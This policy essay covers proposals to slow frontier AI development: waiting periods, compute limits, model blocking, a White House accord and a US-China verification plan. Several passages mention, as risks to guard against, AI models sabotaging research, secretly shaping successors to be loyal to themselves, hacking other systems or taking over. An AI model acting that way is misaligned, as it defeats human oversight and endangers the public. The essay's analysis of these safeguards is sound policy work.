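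Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He noted that the second step would need government support, because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

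In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test and audit the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement.
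5. The law would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles would mostly let outsiders see what companies are doing, while the last two would slow companies down. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A law like this would remove a careful company's main reason for not pausing, because its American competitors would have to wait too. It would also bind a leader that didn't want to be careful.

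Karpf, responding to the September essay, objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it, and they are backed by the threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's employees and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there, and that they will not be independent if Anthropic's funders pay them the same as its employees.

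In Part 2, Amodei partly answers Karpf's objection. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every company and to give the government power to act on what they find. A law would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators or stop them from taking jobs at the companies they evaluate. Still, the objection is a reason for the government to write the rules rather than let the companies set the pace.

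### What a 60-day wait would do

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and has to wait 60 days. Its researchers continue with the previous model until 30 April. If the previous model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast, the researchers do as much in those 60 days as they could have done in 45 days with the new model. The wait has cost the company 15 days. If it has to do this for eight models in a row, it loses 120 days. (These numbers are invented.)

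The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland reports the first two columns below. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to calculate the third. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
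|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would provide an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not achieve this. If the delay kept growing at the same rate as between their two results, a company would have to wait about six months with each model to delay superintelligence by a year.

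Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days are also generous, because they are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could then try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the regulator counted them together.

The AI Futures Project suggested a much stricter version in August, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, so society would have time to react. AI models would also take longer to become able to sabotage research or secretly shape their successors. The rule would have little effect unless AI sped up research dramatically, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have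 less reason to oppose it.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, and it would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work. But a 60-day waiting period does not require a company to do any of that work. The company could spend the time using its old model to improve its next one.

### Limiting computing power or blocking models

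The government could instead limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. In one version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for making its models more capable. Some safety research would also help with capabilities, and the project's forecasters assume this would be worth another 5,000 chips.

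Safety research is often hard to tell apart from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% of chips. A company that used those chips to improve its products would be paying for research that its competitors could copy. Publication could also make the safety work less useful, because companies would be reluctant to test their newest methods if they had to reveal them.

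Of the measures discussed here, this one would most directly force a leader to spend its lead on safety. The company couldn't leave the chips idle or use them all to serve customers. It would also keep its revenue from current models, which would make a slowdown easier to afford.

Amodei prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards. A company would have to show that its model was safe enough before continuing, so the length of the delay would depend on how dangerous the model was. In August, the AI Futures Project saw advantages in this approach. A fixed limit on computing power causes most of its delay early, when AI is still fairly weak and extra time is worth less. A limit based on risk also rewards a company for choosing a safer design, or for withdrawing a model that has tried to make its successor loyal to itself.

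The difficulty is measuring the risk. In the project's example, three companies could each run a roughly 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from AI nearly that precisely, and companies would press the assessors for a low number. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a limit that treats every company alike.

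By December, the AI Futures Project had decided against this approach for now. Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable given the state of the science, and he favours limits on computing power. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts the companies even less than the government to weigh the risks in the public interest. The government could reasonably do both, limiting computing power to slow everyone and blocking the models that look most dangerous.

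### Would China take the lead?

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. That is longer than the American lead, because Chinese companies get some of their progress from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came too close.

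This plan depends on noticing in time that China is close, which is becoming harder as Chinese companies keep more of their best models private. It also depends on how much those companies could do without American models to learn from. *America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from public American ones. If the share is large, American companies could slow China down just by holding back releases. But they could keep developing models internally at nearly full speed, so the American lead would grow without anyone spending it on safety.

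If the estimate of a year is about right, slowing down alone would not immediately give China the lead, but a year is much less than Lifland thinks safety requires. In the AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit, the chance of an AI takeover falls from 75% at full speed to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. These figures are only illustrative, but they explain why the project's members support American rules and still consider them inadequate.

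Lifland wants the United States to pause immediately and negotiate with China during the pause. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei rejects a complete pause, but he would also try to slow China down. To do so, he asks Congress to pass three chip-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which Mowshowitz supports. The bills would lengthen the American lead but would not require anyone to use it for safety.

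### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks they agreed to:

- controls on the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, including measures to stop models from hacking other systems
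- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model, set aside computing power for safety or slow down if it is ahead.

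The accord could still make a later slowdown easier to enforce, since outside auditors would already know the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as evidence that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

Amodei's five principles are still proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although Karpf notes that Altman and Musk had responded favourably to the September essay. Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

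Supporters of a federal law also disagree about whether it should override state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law will help only if it replaces the states' separate rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* took a similar position, accepting limits on state law only if Congress passed safety rules at least as strong as those it had proposed. A weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

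### An agreement with China

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text of the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040", explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how its agreement with China would work:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make these chips, and both governments send inspectors to them.
2. They find the existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest.
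3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each country can monitor what the other is doing.
4. They set a common limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts, keep those AIs under tight control, and use them for alignment research.

China might accept an agreement to slow down because it shares some American worries about AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would in effect trade a lead of several months for China's agreement, and would get about ten years for safety work. Both countries would admit inspectors, whereas under the Baruch Plan the Soviet Union would have had to admit them long before the United States gave up its bombs.

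Each side would have to be able to catch the other cheating, but they wouldn't have to trust each other. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to develop a dangerous AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The project's forecasters therefore want to finish the alignment work within about ten years. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they overwhelmingly expect a secret Chinese project to fail if the checks work as planned.

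A better algorithm could change this calculation, because a country would then need fewer hidden chips. The plan tries to slow the search for such algorithms, but it also relies on what *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls total research transparency. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one critic argued that open publication would help somebody find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted research shared only with people who have security clearance, including Chinese researchers in American laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it secretly.

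The agreement might also collapse. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the American-Russian arms treaty that expired in 2026. If an AI agreement failed, both countries might by then have many more chips than they had been allowed to use for AI research, and progress could suddenly become very fast. "AI 2040" tries to deter this with "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither country could expect to keep its chips and race ahead.

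Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either government could carry out the plan. American data centres belong to private companies, which could go to court, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but much less suited to independent audits and openness. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country would see what the other was doing but not how they would make joint decisions. They might disagree, for instance, about whether AI was safe enough to raise the limit.

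The plan also takes American willingness for granted. Alexander says that it was written to have other countries behave believably, but that it assumes the United States would make wise choices. Greenblatt's Plan C makes the same kind of assumption about a company.

Real cooperation has barely begun. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help in an emergency but would not limit what either country could build. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check compliance with some international agreements, though checking AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles. Research now could make later checks cheaper and less likely to expose each country's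 secrets. The United States could fund that research before deciding whether to slow down and before China agrees to anything.
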